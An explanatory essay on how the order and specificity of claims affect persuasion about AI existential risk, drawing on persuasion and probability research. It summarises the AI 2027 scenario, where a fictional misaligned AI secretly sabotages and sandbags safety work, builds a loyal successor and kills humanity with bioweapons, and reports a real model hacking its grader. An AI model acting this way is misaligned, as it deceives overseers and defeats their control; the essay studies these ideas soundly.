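# How the Order and Specificity of Claims Affect Whether AI Risk Is Taken Seriously

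## What is being claimed about AI risk, and what an audience can do with it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. For decades the idea was confined to science fiction and a few small circles of researchers. Since 2023, leading computer scientists and chief executives of the companies that build the most capable systems have publicly backed it, but it is still disputed. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) pooled the work of more than 100 experts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, they cautioned that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential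 risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims".

Anyone who wants to warn the public or a government about AI risk has to decide what to say first, how much detail to give and whose authority to cite. Climate scientists and epidemiologists have faced the same decisions. The level of detail is especially difficult to choose because a story of how AI systems take over helps listeners picture the risk but also gives them specifics to dispute. The evidence on whether such stories help or hurt with sceptical experts and policymakers is hard to interpret without knowing what the warnings claim and what would count as success.

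### The general argument

The case that advanced AI is dangerous does not need a story. The careers charity 80,000 Hours breaks it into core claims in 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, and a *Summary* of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay on power-seeking AI covers much of the same ground. Put together, and with the details left out, the argument runs like this:

1. Companies will probably build AI systems much more capable than today's, able to plan and to pursue long-term goals.
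2. Those goals may differ from what anyone intended. Developers shape a system by training it and watching how it behaves, and they cannot write its goals in directly.
3. A system that plans well will find money, influence, weapons and computing power useful for almost any goal, so it may seek power over people.
4. Such systems could succeed, and humanity might have no way to take control back.
5. Companies and countries in competition may deploy the systems anyway, because holding back means falling behind.

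This general argument does not specify a company, weapon or year. A sceptic can dispute any step, for instance by arguing that ordinary training will be good enough, or that a clever system without a body could not defeat a government. The argument's defenders do not treat the matter as settled either. In *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, Zershaaneh describes the empirical support for worries about power-seeking as real but far from definitive.

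### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a prominent one-sentence version of the warning. It was signed by people including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

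The sentence describes no mechanism. It also gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it without discomfort. It makes a claim about priority and conveys the scale of the risk by comparing it to two dangers the reader already takes seriously.

The statement was deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes its preamble, which says that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. The statement included no mechanisms, but Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reports that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed several in an email to a news outlet, including AI-designed bioweapons. Advocates have since used the sentence without the mechanisms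 in briefings for lawmakers.

### A takeover story: AI 2027

A takeover story is a step-by-step account of how AI systems could overpower humans, with named actors, means or dates. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and experts have argued about it since.

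AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026, these systems make its work on algorithms 50% faster. China merges its AI efforts into one project but stays behind, and in February 2027 it steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so whoever copies them has the model. A month later, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and runs about 300,000 copies at roughly 50 times human thinking speed.

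Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its training has left it with goals other than the ones its developers wrote down. Its goals are to continue doing AI research and gain influence, and it secretly sabotages the safety work that might expose this. The staff find evidence of the sabotage. When they add random noise to Agent-4, its performance on some safety tasks improves, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal workings also detect thoughts of deception and takeover. Someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government people must now decide whether to shelve Agent-4 while the Chinese project is two months behind.

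The story splits here, and in the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins over Washington through ordinary but extremely skilled lobbying. In 2028 robots start building factories that build more robots. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, arrange a peace deal that merges them into one. In mid-2030 the merged system releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the survivors.

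In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses for a few months and moves to a safer design, and with some luck its next systems do what people want. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, that the team had tried to write a more robust happy ending with a longer slowdown but could not make the geopolitics believable.

He also acknowledged that detailed claims are less likely to be true than vague ones, but said they give people a hypothesis to argue with. In his experience, a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument.

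### Three kinds of specificity

A claim is specific to the extent that it gives particulars, and there are at least three kinds of particulars. People tend to call *AI 2027* specific and the 2023 statement vague, as if specificity were a single scale.

One kind of claim is the hypothetical mechanism, such as biological weapons in 2030. It illustrates that a path to catastrophe exists, but is rarely a prediction that events will take that path. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%. As he recalled, the exact goals the team gave its AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Refuting the mechanism therefore doesn't refute the general argument, though a listener who finds the mechanism ridiculous may think it does.

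Dates and probabilities can eventually be checked against what happens. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' mode, the single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at practically all mental work. Their medians, the years by which they thought such a system was as likely as not, were later; Kokotajlo's was 2028. Few readers distinguish modes from medians. When the forecasts changed, *The Guardian* ran an article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* found substantial errors in several articles, including this one.

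A storyline also hides how unsure its writers are, because a plot has to pick one moment for each event. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review, points out that Lifland's own 80% range for one of the hurdles between existing systems and a superhuman coder ran from two weeks to 18 months. But specific dates also let people check the story against what happens. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), members of the team judged that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. They thought the early-2026 chapter on automated coding had been close to accurate and the mid-2026 chapter on China's national AI push mostly wrong.

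The third kind of claim is about an incident that has already happened. OpenAI researchers caught one of their models hacking its grading system during training to get higher scores, partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. *AI 2027* mentions the case in a side note. A sceptic can look it up, unlike a predicted bioweapon attack in 2030. The incident supports the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but it is not evidence that such a system could overpower a country.

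Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a message is, regardless of what it commits the speaker to. "A 12% chance by 2040" is specific but dull, while "The machines will devour us" is vivid even though it commits the speaker to almost nothing. If an experiment adds a plot, a year, a news item and gore all at once and readers react, the researchers can't tell which additions caused the reaction.

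### Four outcomes

Whether a message "worked" is also ambiguous, because studies of persuasion measure at least four different outcomes. The first is belief in the risk, which is whether listeners think the danger is real, or how probable they think it is. The second is priority, which is where they rank it against other problems, including present harms from AI such as job loss, deepfakes and harm to children. The third is willingness to act, which covers signing, donating, voting for a bill or changing one's research. The fourth is trust in the speaker, which is whether listeners judge the person expert and honest, and so whether they will listen next time.

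People can believe that AI is dangerous and still give it very little priority. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, but the same people may well say prices or health care if asked to name the country's biggest problem. *AI 2027* predicted that 20% of Americans would name AI as the most important problem by October 2027. In their mid-2026 review, the forecasters called public salience their biggest predictive error so far. AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, yet the survey they had chosen to measure its salience showed no progress.

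One message can also raise belief in some readers and lose the goodwill of others. Lifland's impression was that many readers moved towards thinking "it could happen quickly", as the authors had hoped, while some fixed on exactly 2027, the year on the cover, or were annoyed when it turned out not to be the authors' median. This is one author's recollection and nobody measured it, but it is plausible enough that a study which reports only belief leaves out something a campaigner needs to know. For someone who will brief the same legislator five times, trust may matter more than any change in belief from the first meeting.

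### Effect size

Researchers express how far a message moved people as an effect size. The usual one, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group differ from each other. Suppose 1,000 people read a pitch about AI risk, another 1,000 read something unrelated, and all of them rate their concern from 0 to 100. The pitch group averages 55, the other group 50, and the standard deviation in each is 25. Then

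d = (55 − 50) / 25 = 0.2.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the two groups overlap by about 92%. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who read the pitch will be the more concerned about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the pitch had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Small effects can still matter at the extremes of the scale, though. If "very concerned" means a score above 75, about 159 people in the comparison group are very concerned, compared with about 212 in the pitch group. Some studies instead report a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.1.

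### A sample pitch

Order and detail are easier to discuss with an example whose parts can move. Here is an invented pitch to a member of Congress, in general terms and in harms-first order:

> People already use AI to make sexual deepfakes of their classmates, and firms use it in place of junior staff. Companies are building AI systems that could outperform people at almost everything, and nobody knows how to make sure such systems keep to human goals. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future. Congress should require independent safety tests before the most capable systems go into use.

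The existential-first order uses the same sentences and moves only the present harms:

> Companies are building AI systems that could outperform people at almost everything, and nobody knows how to make sure they keep to human goals. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future. People already use AI to make sexual deepfakes of their classmates, and firms use it in place of junior staff. Congress should require independent safety tests before the most capable systems go into use.

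If the two versions leave different impressions, that is an order effect, since the claims are identical. For the detailed version, in either order, a short takeover story replaces the sentence about humanity losing control:

> Suppose a company lets its best AI system design the next one. The system developed its own goals in training, and it builds a successor that shares them and passes every safety test. Governments give the successor control of their factories and weapons because rival countries are doing the same. Once its robots can keep the power on without people, the successor releases an engineered virus, and humanity permanently loses control of its future.

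The detailed version adds a mechanism but no date or real incident. It is also longer and much more vivid, so a fair comparison with the general version would have to account for length and vividness.

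## How the order of claims affects persuasion

The two versions of the sample pitch make the same claims and differ only in where they mention present harms. Psychologists have studied the effects of order since the 1920s, but mostly in debates, where two speakers argue opposite sides in turn. Those experiments sometimes show primacy, an advantage for what people hear first, and sometimes recency, an advantage for what they hear last. Much of the later research is about when each effect occurs.

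### Primacy and recency

Lund ran the classic early experiment in 1925, which Murphy and Murphy describe in *Experimental Social Psychology*. He wrote strong arguments for and against three propositions, including one on whether all men should have equal political rights. Six groups of 20 students read both sides, three groups starting with the arguments in favour and the other three with the arguments against. All the students rated their belief from −10 to +10 before reading, after the first text and after the second.

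One group of students began at an average of +0.5. The arguments in favour raised it to +6.8, and the arguments against then lowered it to +3.3. The first text therefore moved the average by 6.3 points and the second by 3.5. The first text also had the larger effect in the data as a whole, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion".

The law did not last. In the 1950s the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues studied how the order of arguments affects persuasion. Smith recounts in *Primacy/Recency Effects* that many studies from that period found primacy, others found recency and some found neither.

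Miller and Campbell (1959) showed that timing alone could produce any of the three. They edited the transcript of a damages suit over a defective vaporizer so that all the material for the plaintiff stood in one block and all the material for the other side in another. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* gives the outcomes:

- People who heard both blocks and judged immediately showed no order effect.
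- People who heard both blocks back to back and judged a week later favoured the side that had gone first.
- People who heard the blocks a week apart and judged right after the second favoured the side that had gone last.

These results suggest that an advocate for AI regulation would do better to testify first if an industry witness follows immediately and the vote is weeks away. If the two testify a week apart and the vote comes right after the second hearing, the advocate would do better to testify second.

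The recency result is better supported than its obvious explanation, which is that people forget the side they heard first. After a week's gap, people did remember much more of the side they had just heard, but Smith points out that memory was a weak predictor of persuasion in this line of research.

The effect of order also depends on how hard people think. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, ran two experiments that varied both the order of two opposing messages and how much the topic affected the participants personally. The first message had more influence on the final judgement when the situation encouraged careful thought, and the second had more when it didn't. A plausible reason is that someone who thinks hard about the first message forms a view and reasons for it, then uses those reasons to argue with the second. Someone who is half listening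 forms no such lasting view and goes with the most recent message.

Mock trials provide some evidence that order affects persuasion. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reviews an experiment by Kassin and colleagues in which a lawyer explained an ambiguous piece of evidence either before or after people saw it. People who enjoy thinking were swayed more by explanations given before the evidence, and people who don't were swayed more by those given after.

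The pattern depends on how the arguments are laid out. In two experiments on a proposed exam policy, it held when the arguments came in labelled blocks for and against. When the arguments came unsorted, as they usually do in real conversations about AI risk, the pattern reversed, and the people most motivated to think were more easily swayed by the arguments that came last.

### Judging as you go

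Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) proposed a model of why the last item often wins when people update after every piece of evidence. The idea is that evidence moves a belief in proportion to the room left in that direction. In a simplified version, let S be the strength of a belief, from 0 to 1, and w the weight of a piece of evidence. Then

supporting evidence: new S = S + w(1 − S)

opposing evidence: new S = S − wS

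Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.5, hears one supporting item and one opposing item, each with a weight of 0.4, and updates it after each. If the supporting item comes first, the belief rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.42. If the opposing item comes first, it falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.58. The second item has more influence in both cases, although neither is stronger. For people who wait until the end and make a single judgement, Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy, meaning that the first item has more influence.

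Lund's results are hard to reconcile with this model, because the students rated their belief after each text and still favoured the first. One possible reason, which Hovland's group suggested in 1957, is that people who commit to a position after hearing only one side may feel bound to keep it.

A commitment seems to help either the first message or the last, depending on what people commit to. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people in Germany who believed that homeopathy works. They read about individual studies in its favour and about the scientific consensus that it does no better than a placebo. Between the two messages, they rated how trustworthy research on homeopathy is.

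People rated the research higher if they read the favourable studies first, giving it 5.35 rather than 4.81 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. They were then more likely to say that homeopathy does not work, by 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. Having just called the research trustworthy, they apparently found it harder to dismiss its overall conclusion. In the third experiment, some participants did not rate the research. Among those who did, putting the favourable studies first raised disbelief by 18 points. Among the others, it lowered disbelief by 3 points, which is not distinguishable from no effect.

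Engel and colleagues gave 221 people, and then another 332, a mock case about money stolen from a company safe, and asked some of them halfway through which way they were leaning. In both studies, the evidence that came last had more influence, and asking people which way they were leaning made no difference. Of the order experiments, these come closest to the problem of a hostile audience, but the result is mostly about the effect of the halfway question and may not generalise.

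### When people can look things up

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose what participants read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) instead let people choose their own information about health care reform over time. Earlier studies that didn't offer this choice had found that a message's effect faded. In this study the effect lasted, and the first framing people saw dominated their opinion. Its advantage was just as large whether or not the message was repeated later.

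*What a Difference a Day Made?*, a more conventional experiment with 1,324 people, found the opposite: when news stories framed an issue in competing ways, the latest framing had the strongest effect. Public debate about AI looks more like the set-up Druckman and colleagues used, since anyone who hears a warning can search for more information. It is less clear which framing of AI people met first. Most people had come across AI in films, adverts and their own phones long before anyone warned them about it, so a campaigner who opens with existential risk may not be giving them their first impression of AI.

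All of this concerns opposing messages, but in the sample pitch a single speaker makes several claims on the same side. That is closer to Solomon Asch's 1946 work on first impressions. Asch read people a list of adjectives describing an imaginary person. They formed a better impression when the list began with "intelligent" and ended with "envious" than when he reversed it. Asch thought the early words changed the meaning of the later ones. For example, stubbornness can seem like conviction in someone already described as intelligent.

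### Distance from what the listener believes

An early claim might also make a later one easier to accept. This idea usually rests on social judgement theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Hovland set out in 1961. The theory divides positions on an issue into those a person finds acceptable, those they reject, and those in between, on which they have no firm view. Listeners think a claim near their acceptable range is closer to their own opinion than it is, while a claim in the range they reject seems more extreme than it is, and they tend to judge it unfair and keep their original opinion. People who care a lot about an issue reject more positions.

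Hovland, Harvey and Sherif had tested part of this in Oklahoma, where the ban on alcohol was a current political issue. Committed supporters of the ban thought a mildly anti-ban speech was unfair and more hostile to the ban than it was. People whose own view was close to the speech thought it was fair.

A member of Congress might accept that AI systems make harmful mistakes, have no firm view on whether one could cause a disaster as bad as a major industrial accident, and find the idea of AI causing human extinction silly. If the theory is right, a pitch that opens with extinction will do little to persuade this person. A pitch about a disaster on the scale of an industrial accident might shift what they are willing to consider enough that they would later listen to an argument about extinction. How far a claim can depart from an audience's views also depends on the speaker. In a well-known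 experiment on sleep advice, an expert could go further from common opinion than a non-expert and still be persuasive.

The theory supports the first half of this advice better than the second. It predicts that people will dismiss claims far from their own view, but it seems optimistic to expect their boundaries to move between the first and third sentences of a 30-second pitch. Small steps work better spread over several meetings, if they work at all. The audience may also see where the steps are heading. A legislator who knows the visitor's organisation was founded to prevent extinction will hear the opening about deepfakes with that in mind, and may feel manipulated when the subject changes.

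People who work on AI risk talk about inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and what the speaker wants to conclude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, described it in the 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. Yudkowsky argued that people badly underestimate this distance because humans evolved in small groups where everybody knew roughly the same things and one step of explanation was usually enough. Speakers therefore start too far along in the argument, and their claims sound like bare assertions. Yudkowsky offered this to explain a familiar frustration and did not test it experimentally.

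Social judgement theory and inferential distance both favour starting close to the listener, but Sherif and Hovland's theory measures distance from the listener's existing opinion, while Yudkowsky's concept measures how much background the listener lacks. A machine learning researcher may know every premise of the general argument and still reject its conclusion, so explaining how training works will only annoy them. Many members of the public will tell pollsters that AI threatens humanity, but may assume that programmers type in a system's goals line by line. They have no strong opinion to overcome, but they do need an explanation of how training works.

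### Small and large requests first

Salespeople and fundraisers sometimes make a small request before a larger one, a sequence known as the foot-in-the-door technique. Freedman and Fraser (1966) asked householders in California to put up a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. About 17% of those who received only this request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier been asked to display a tiny sign on the same subject.

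The other sequence, the door-in-the-face technique, starts with a request so large that almost everyone refuses. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and about 17% agreed. When the researchers first asked for two hours of volunteering a week for at least two years, then asked for the zoo trip after a refusal, 50% agreed to the trip.

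Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show much smaller gains. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) covered both techniques and found average effects below r = 0.2 even in favourable conditions. Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012) pooled 35 years of experiments on the large-request-first technique. It made people more likely to say yes (r of about 0.13), but the researchers could not establish that it made them more likely to follow through.

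The foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face techniques are poor models for the sample pitch, because the usual explanations of both are about what people do. Opening with deepfakes resembles the first technique, and opening with the end of human control resembles the second. In the usual explanations, someone who has displayed a small sign starts to think of themselves as a supporter of road safety, and someone who has watched a requester back down feels they owe a concession in return. But nobody owes a speaker belief in a factual claim, and a speaker who opens with "humanity could permanently lose control of its future" and retreats to "well, deepfakes are a problem" casts doubt on their own first claim.

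The techniques do apply to the last sentence of the pitch, where the speaker asks Congress to require safety tests. An advocate could first ask a member of Congress for a ban on training larger models, expect a refusal, and settle for the tests. Or they could ask the member to attend a briefing this month, then to co-sponsor a bill in the spring. Both approaches are meant to make the member more willing to act, and there is little reason to expect either to change what the member believes.

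### Raising objections before anyone else does

A two-sided message states objections to its own claim. During the Second World War, Hovland and colleagues tested one-sided and two-sided messages about the war against Japan. The one-sided message worked better on people who already agreed with its claim, and the two-sided message worked better on people who didn't.

Later meta-analyses, by Allen in 1991 and O'Keefe in 1999, found that refutational messages, which raise an objection and answer it, are on average more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that leave the objection unanswered are on average less persuasive. Both differences are small, below r = 0.1 in O'Keefe's analysis. Advertising is a partial exception. An advert that admits a flaw without answering it gains credibility, because readers expect adverts to hide their weaknesses, and seems to lose nothing in persuasiveness.

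For AI risk, an unanswered objection would be "Some engineers think ordinary training will keep these systems under control." A refutational version would add, "but training has already produced a model that hacked its own grading system." The objection alone gives a sceptic a reason to stop listening. Adding the reply shows that the speaker knows the objection and has a response.

The homeopathy experiments give reason not to expect too much from candour. In the third, one group read only the scientific consensus, without the studies that disagreed. Three of the four two-sided versions did worse than this plain message. The fourth, which put the favourable studies first and then asked for a rating of trust, was not significantly worse.

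Researchers also disagree on where in a message a concession should go. Xu and Petty (2024) found that people were more open to the other side when the message acknowledged their own view at the end. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* suggests that the version with the early acknowledgement might have done badly because it began by announcing that the writer would explain why face masks are important, so readers knew the concession was a preliminary. Xu and Petty also measured a different outcome, openness, while the homeopathy experiments measured stated belief.

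Two-sided messages have a clearer advantage when the audience will hear the other side later. Lumsdaine and Janis (1953) tested this with one-sided and two-sided versions of a radio programme arguing that the Soviet Union was at least five years away from producing atomic bombs in large numbers. Among listeners who heard no rebuttal, the two versions did about equally well. Among those who later heard one, the one-sided version had a net effect of 2%, compared with 61% for the two-sided version. According to the textbook chapter *The Communication*, Hovland, Janis and Kelley concluded from this experiment and the wartime one that two-sided messages do better in the long run if the audience starts out opposed or will hear counterpropaganda, while one-sided messages do better if the audience already agrees and never hears a reply.

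William McGuire developed this into a theory of inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. In this theory, hearing a weak version of an objection along with its answer prepares people to resist a stronger version later. McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) tested beliefs that hardly anyone had heard questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. On a 15-point scale, agreement was about 12.6 among people who never read an attack on the belief and 6.6 among those who read one unprepared. Reading supporting arguments beforehand hardly helped, with agreement at 7.4. Agreement was 10.3 among people who had first read objections together with their refutations. Banas and Rains (2010) pooled later experiments and found that inoculated people resisted attacks better than people with no preparation (d of about 0.43).

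That is large by the standards of this literature. But inoculation protects a belief that someone already holds, and the original experiments used beliefs that almost everyone held. A campaigner can use it on a sympathetic legislator who will soon hear from a lobbyist that talk of extinction is science fiction, or that it distracts from present harms. It comes too late for a legislator who already agrees with the lobbyist.

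### What this predicts for the sample pitch

Suppose the speaker wants the member of Congress to take existential risk seriously. If Haugtvedt and Wegener's result carries over from debates to a single speech, a member who thinks carefully about AI should give more weight to the opening, which favours existential-first, while a less attentive member should give more weight to the end, which favours harms-first because loss of control comes just before the request. Timing is a further complication, because the first message in the vaporizer case had the advantage when people decided a week later, and legislation takes much longer than a week.

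Social judgement theory favours harms-first for any member who finds extinction far-fetched. But that member may well also be a careful listener, such as a sceptic who has read up on the subject. The two predictions then conflict, because an opening on existential risk would get both the most weight and the most resistance. Asch's result suggests that this opening might also affect how the member hears the rest of the pitch, so that the sentence about deepfakes sounds like an afterthought from someone with strange priorities. Harms-first has a similar problem, because the member may assume the whole pitch is about online safety and hear the sentence about losing control as rhetoric.

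Inferential distance supports harms-first less than it might seem to. Deepfakes and job losses are familiar, but they are not steps in the general argument. A teenager who makes a deepfake is misusing a tool that did what it was told, which gives the listener no reason to think that a system could have goals of its own. The model that hacked its grading system is less familiar but a much better first step. That incident is still close to the listener's world, since it has already happened, and it would lead into the general argument.

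Adding an objection and answering it is the only change that raises no conflict between primacy and recency, and neither version of the pitch does it. A sentence on whether ordinary training is good enough, followed by a reply, would suit a sceptical member whichever order the pitch used, and would prepare the member for the next lobbyist.

Any of these gains would probably be small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices a persuader might face, such as whether to tell a story or how strong a threat to use. The better and worse options typically differed in persuasiveness by only about r = 0.10. This figure compares the two messages with each other, so both may still be persuasive.

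O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated prediction intervals, which give the range of results to expect from the next study rather than the range in which the average probably lies. The intervals typically ran from below zero to above it, so the option that is better on average will sometimes be worse. This was still true when they specified conditions such as the kind of audience or topic. The predictions for the sample pitch depend on conditions of this kind: how carefully the member listens, how long it is until the vote, and how far-fetched extinction seems.

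## Why a more detailed story is less probable but can seem more likely

The detailed version of the sample pitch replaces one sentence about losing control with a short takeover story. Each detail helps the listener picture the danger but also makes the claim less likely to be true, because one more thing has to happen.

### The conjunction rule

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Every future in which AI systems take over and release a virus is also a future in which they take over. A takeover with a virus therefore cannot be more probable than a takeover with or without one.

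The cost of each detail depends on how likely it is once the earlier ones have happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose a story has six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the steps before it have happened. The probability of the whole story is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so a listener could find every step convincing and still be right to think the whole story unlikely. With twelve such steps, the probability falls to about 7%.

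### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems and found that they often judged a narrower event more probable than a broader one that includes it. In the best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

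Another experiment is closer to AI risk because it was about forecasts. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, were split into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

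Added details seem to make a story more believable when they supply a cause. Undergraduates gave a 2.2% chance to a North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that causes such a flood. A motive can have the same effect. Students considering the possible findings of a police investigation into a secretive importer ranked "killed one of his employees" as less likely than "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police". In similar problems, a motive tended to raise the judged probability of an act if it explained the act well, seemed fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to people unprompted. Newcomers may well accept that an AI system would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal as a good explanation, and one they would not have thought of themselves. A sceptic would dispute that this motive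 is likely.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by how well a description matches their picture of a person, or by how readily a cause would produce an effect, rather than by counting possibilities. A diplomatic break is quite likely if there is an invasion, and this raises people's estimate that both will happen. Details that clash don't have this effect. Students judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either half. So details that strike the listener as absurd shouldn't make a takeover story seem more plausible.

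No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. Those who estimated the break alone may not have thought of Poland, in which case 0.14% was too low and the story gave the other group useful information. Or the story may have led the other group to estimate too high. Neither event happened, but that does little to show which explanation is right, because both groups had put the chance below 1%.

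### Asking about numbers of people

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, has argued that such errors shrink or disappear when the question is about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had found an example themselves. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% made that error.

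Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The ‘Conjunction Fallacy’ Revisited*, traced much of the conjunction fallacy to the word "probability", which in ordinary speech can mean that something is plausible or makes a credible story. They asked 18 students to paraphrase the word as they had understood it in the Linda problem, and only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. In the studies they reviewed, a median of 87% of people broke the conjunction rule when ranking statements about Linda by probability, against 17% when estimating frequencies. They attributed less than half of this gap to the switch from ranking to estimating.

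People in those studies saw both statements and could notice that one included the other, whereas someone who reads a takeover story sees only the story. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about how asking for frequencies affects judgments when people see only one description, and they tested it with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they asked each participant how many of 100 people like Linda fit a single description.

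In their first experiment, participants also estimated the number of high school teachers, for comparison. The average estimate was 24.6 for bank tellers and 39.9 for "bank tellers and feminists". Hertwig suspected that some people read this phrase as covering anyone who was either, so the team also tried "bank tellers and are feminists", which averaged 40.2. When the team removed the question about teachers, the average for the clearer phrase was 21.8, close to the 21.4 for bank tellers, but the average for the ambiguous phrase was still higher, at 30.4. With five comparison items, both phrases again got higher estimates than bank tellers. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override their intuition.

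In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test without comparison items on 1,032 people. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for the ambiguous phrase and 19.6 for the clearer one, a medium effect (d of about 0.5). They found no such effect for James, a rebellious artist's son who might be a Republican. The bias therefore occurs even when people estimate frequencies, but it depends heavily on the content, so added detail doesn't always make a story more believable.

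The forecasters in Istanbul chose their answers from a scale of percentages, so they probably didn't think they were being asked which story was better. It is unclear whether asking about frequencies would have helped them, because there is no obvious group of cases like the Soviet Union to count.

### Unpacking and imagining

A story can also change what people think of the general claim. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out an account of this in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Let s(H) be the support for a hypothesis, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and let A be the alternative. Then

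judged P(H) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Naming particular cases, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually raises a claim's support. Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "it doesn't" has a support of 9, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 1/10, or 10%. A campaigner unpacks the first claim into "through a virus, a cyberattack, a war or in any other way", and its support rises to 2. The judged probability rises to 2/11, or 18%, although the claim still covers the same futures. A sceptic can then unpack the second claim into "training works, regulators step in, progress stalls, or it goes well for some other reason". If that raises its support to 14, the judged probability of catastrophe falls to 2/16, or 12.5%.

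Unpacking a possibility into named parts also makes it seem more likely to experts. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. One group judged the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other group saw three more diagnoses by name, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. In another test, 52 expert physicians each judged one of four prognoses for a heart attack patient. The prognoses covered every possibility without overlapping, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. Unpacking also affected decisions. When a list of possible causes for a woman's headache and fever mentioned only sinusitis, 20% of medical students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32%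 when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

The doctors' lists always allowed for every other possibility, so the longer list was no less probable than the shorter one. A takeover story, by contrast, covers only one route. Hearing it may still raise a listener's estimate of the general claim's probability, because they learn of a route they had overlooked, and the higher estimate can be a correction as easily as a mistake.

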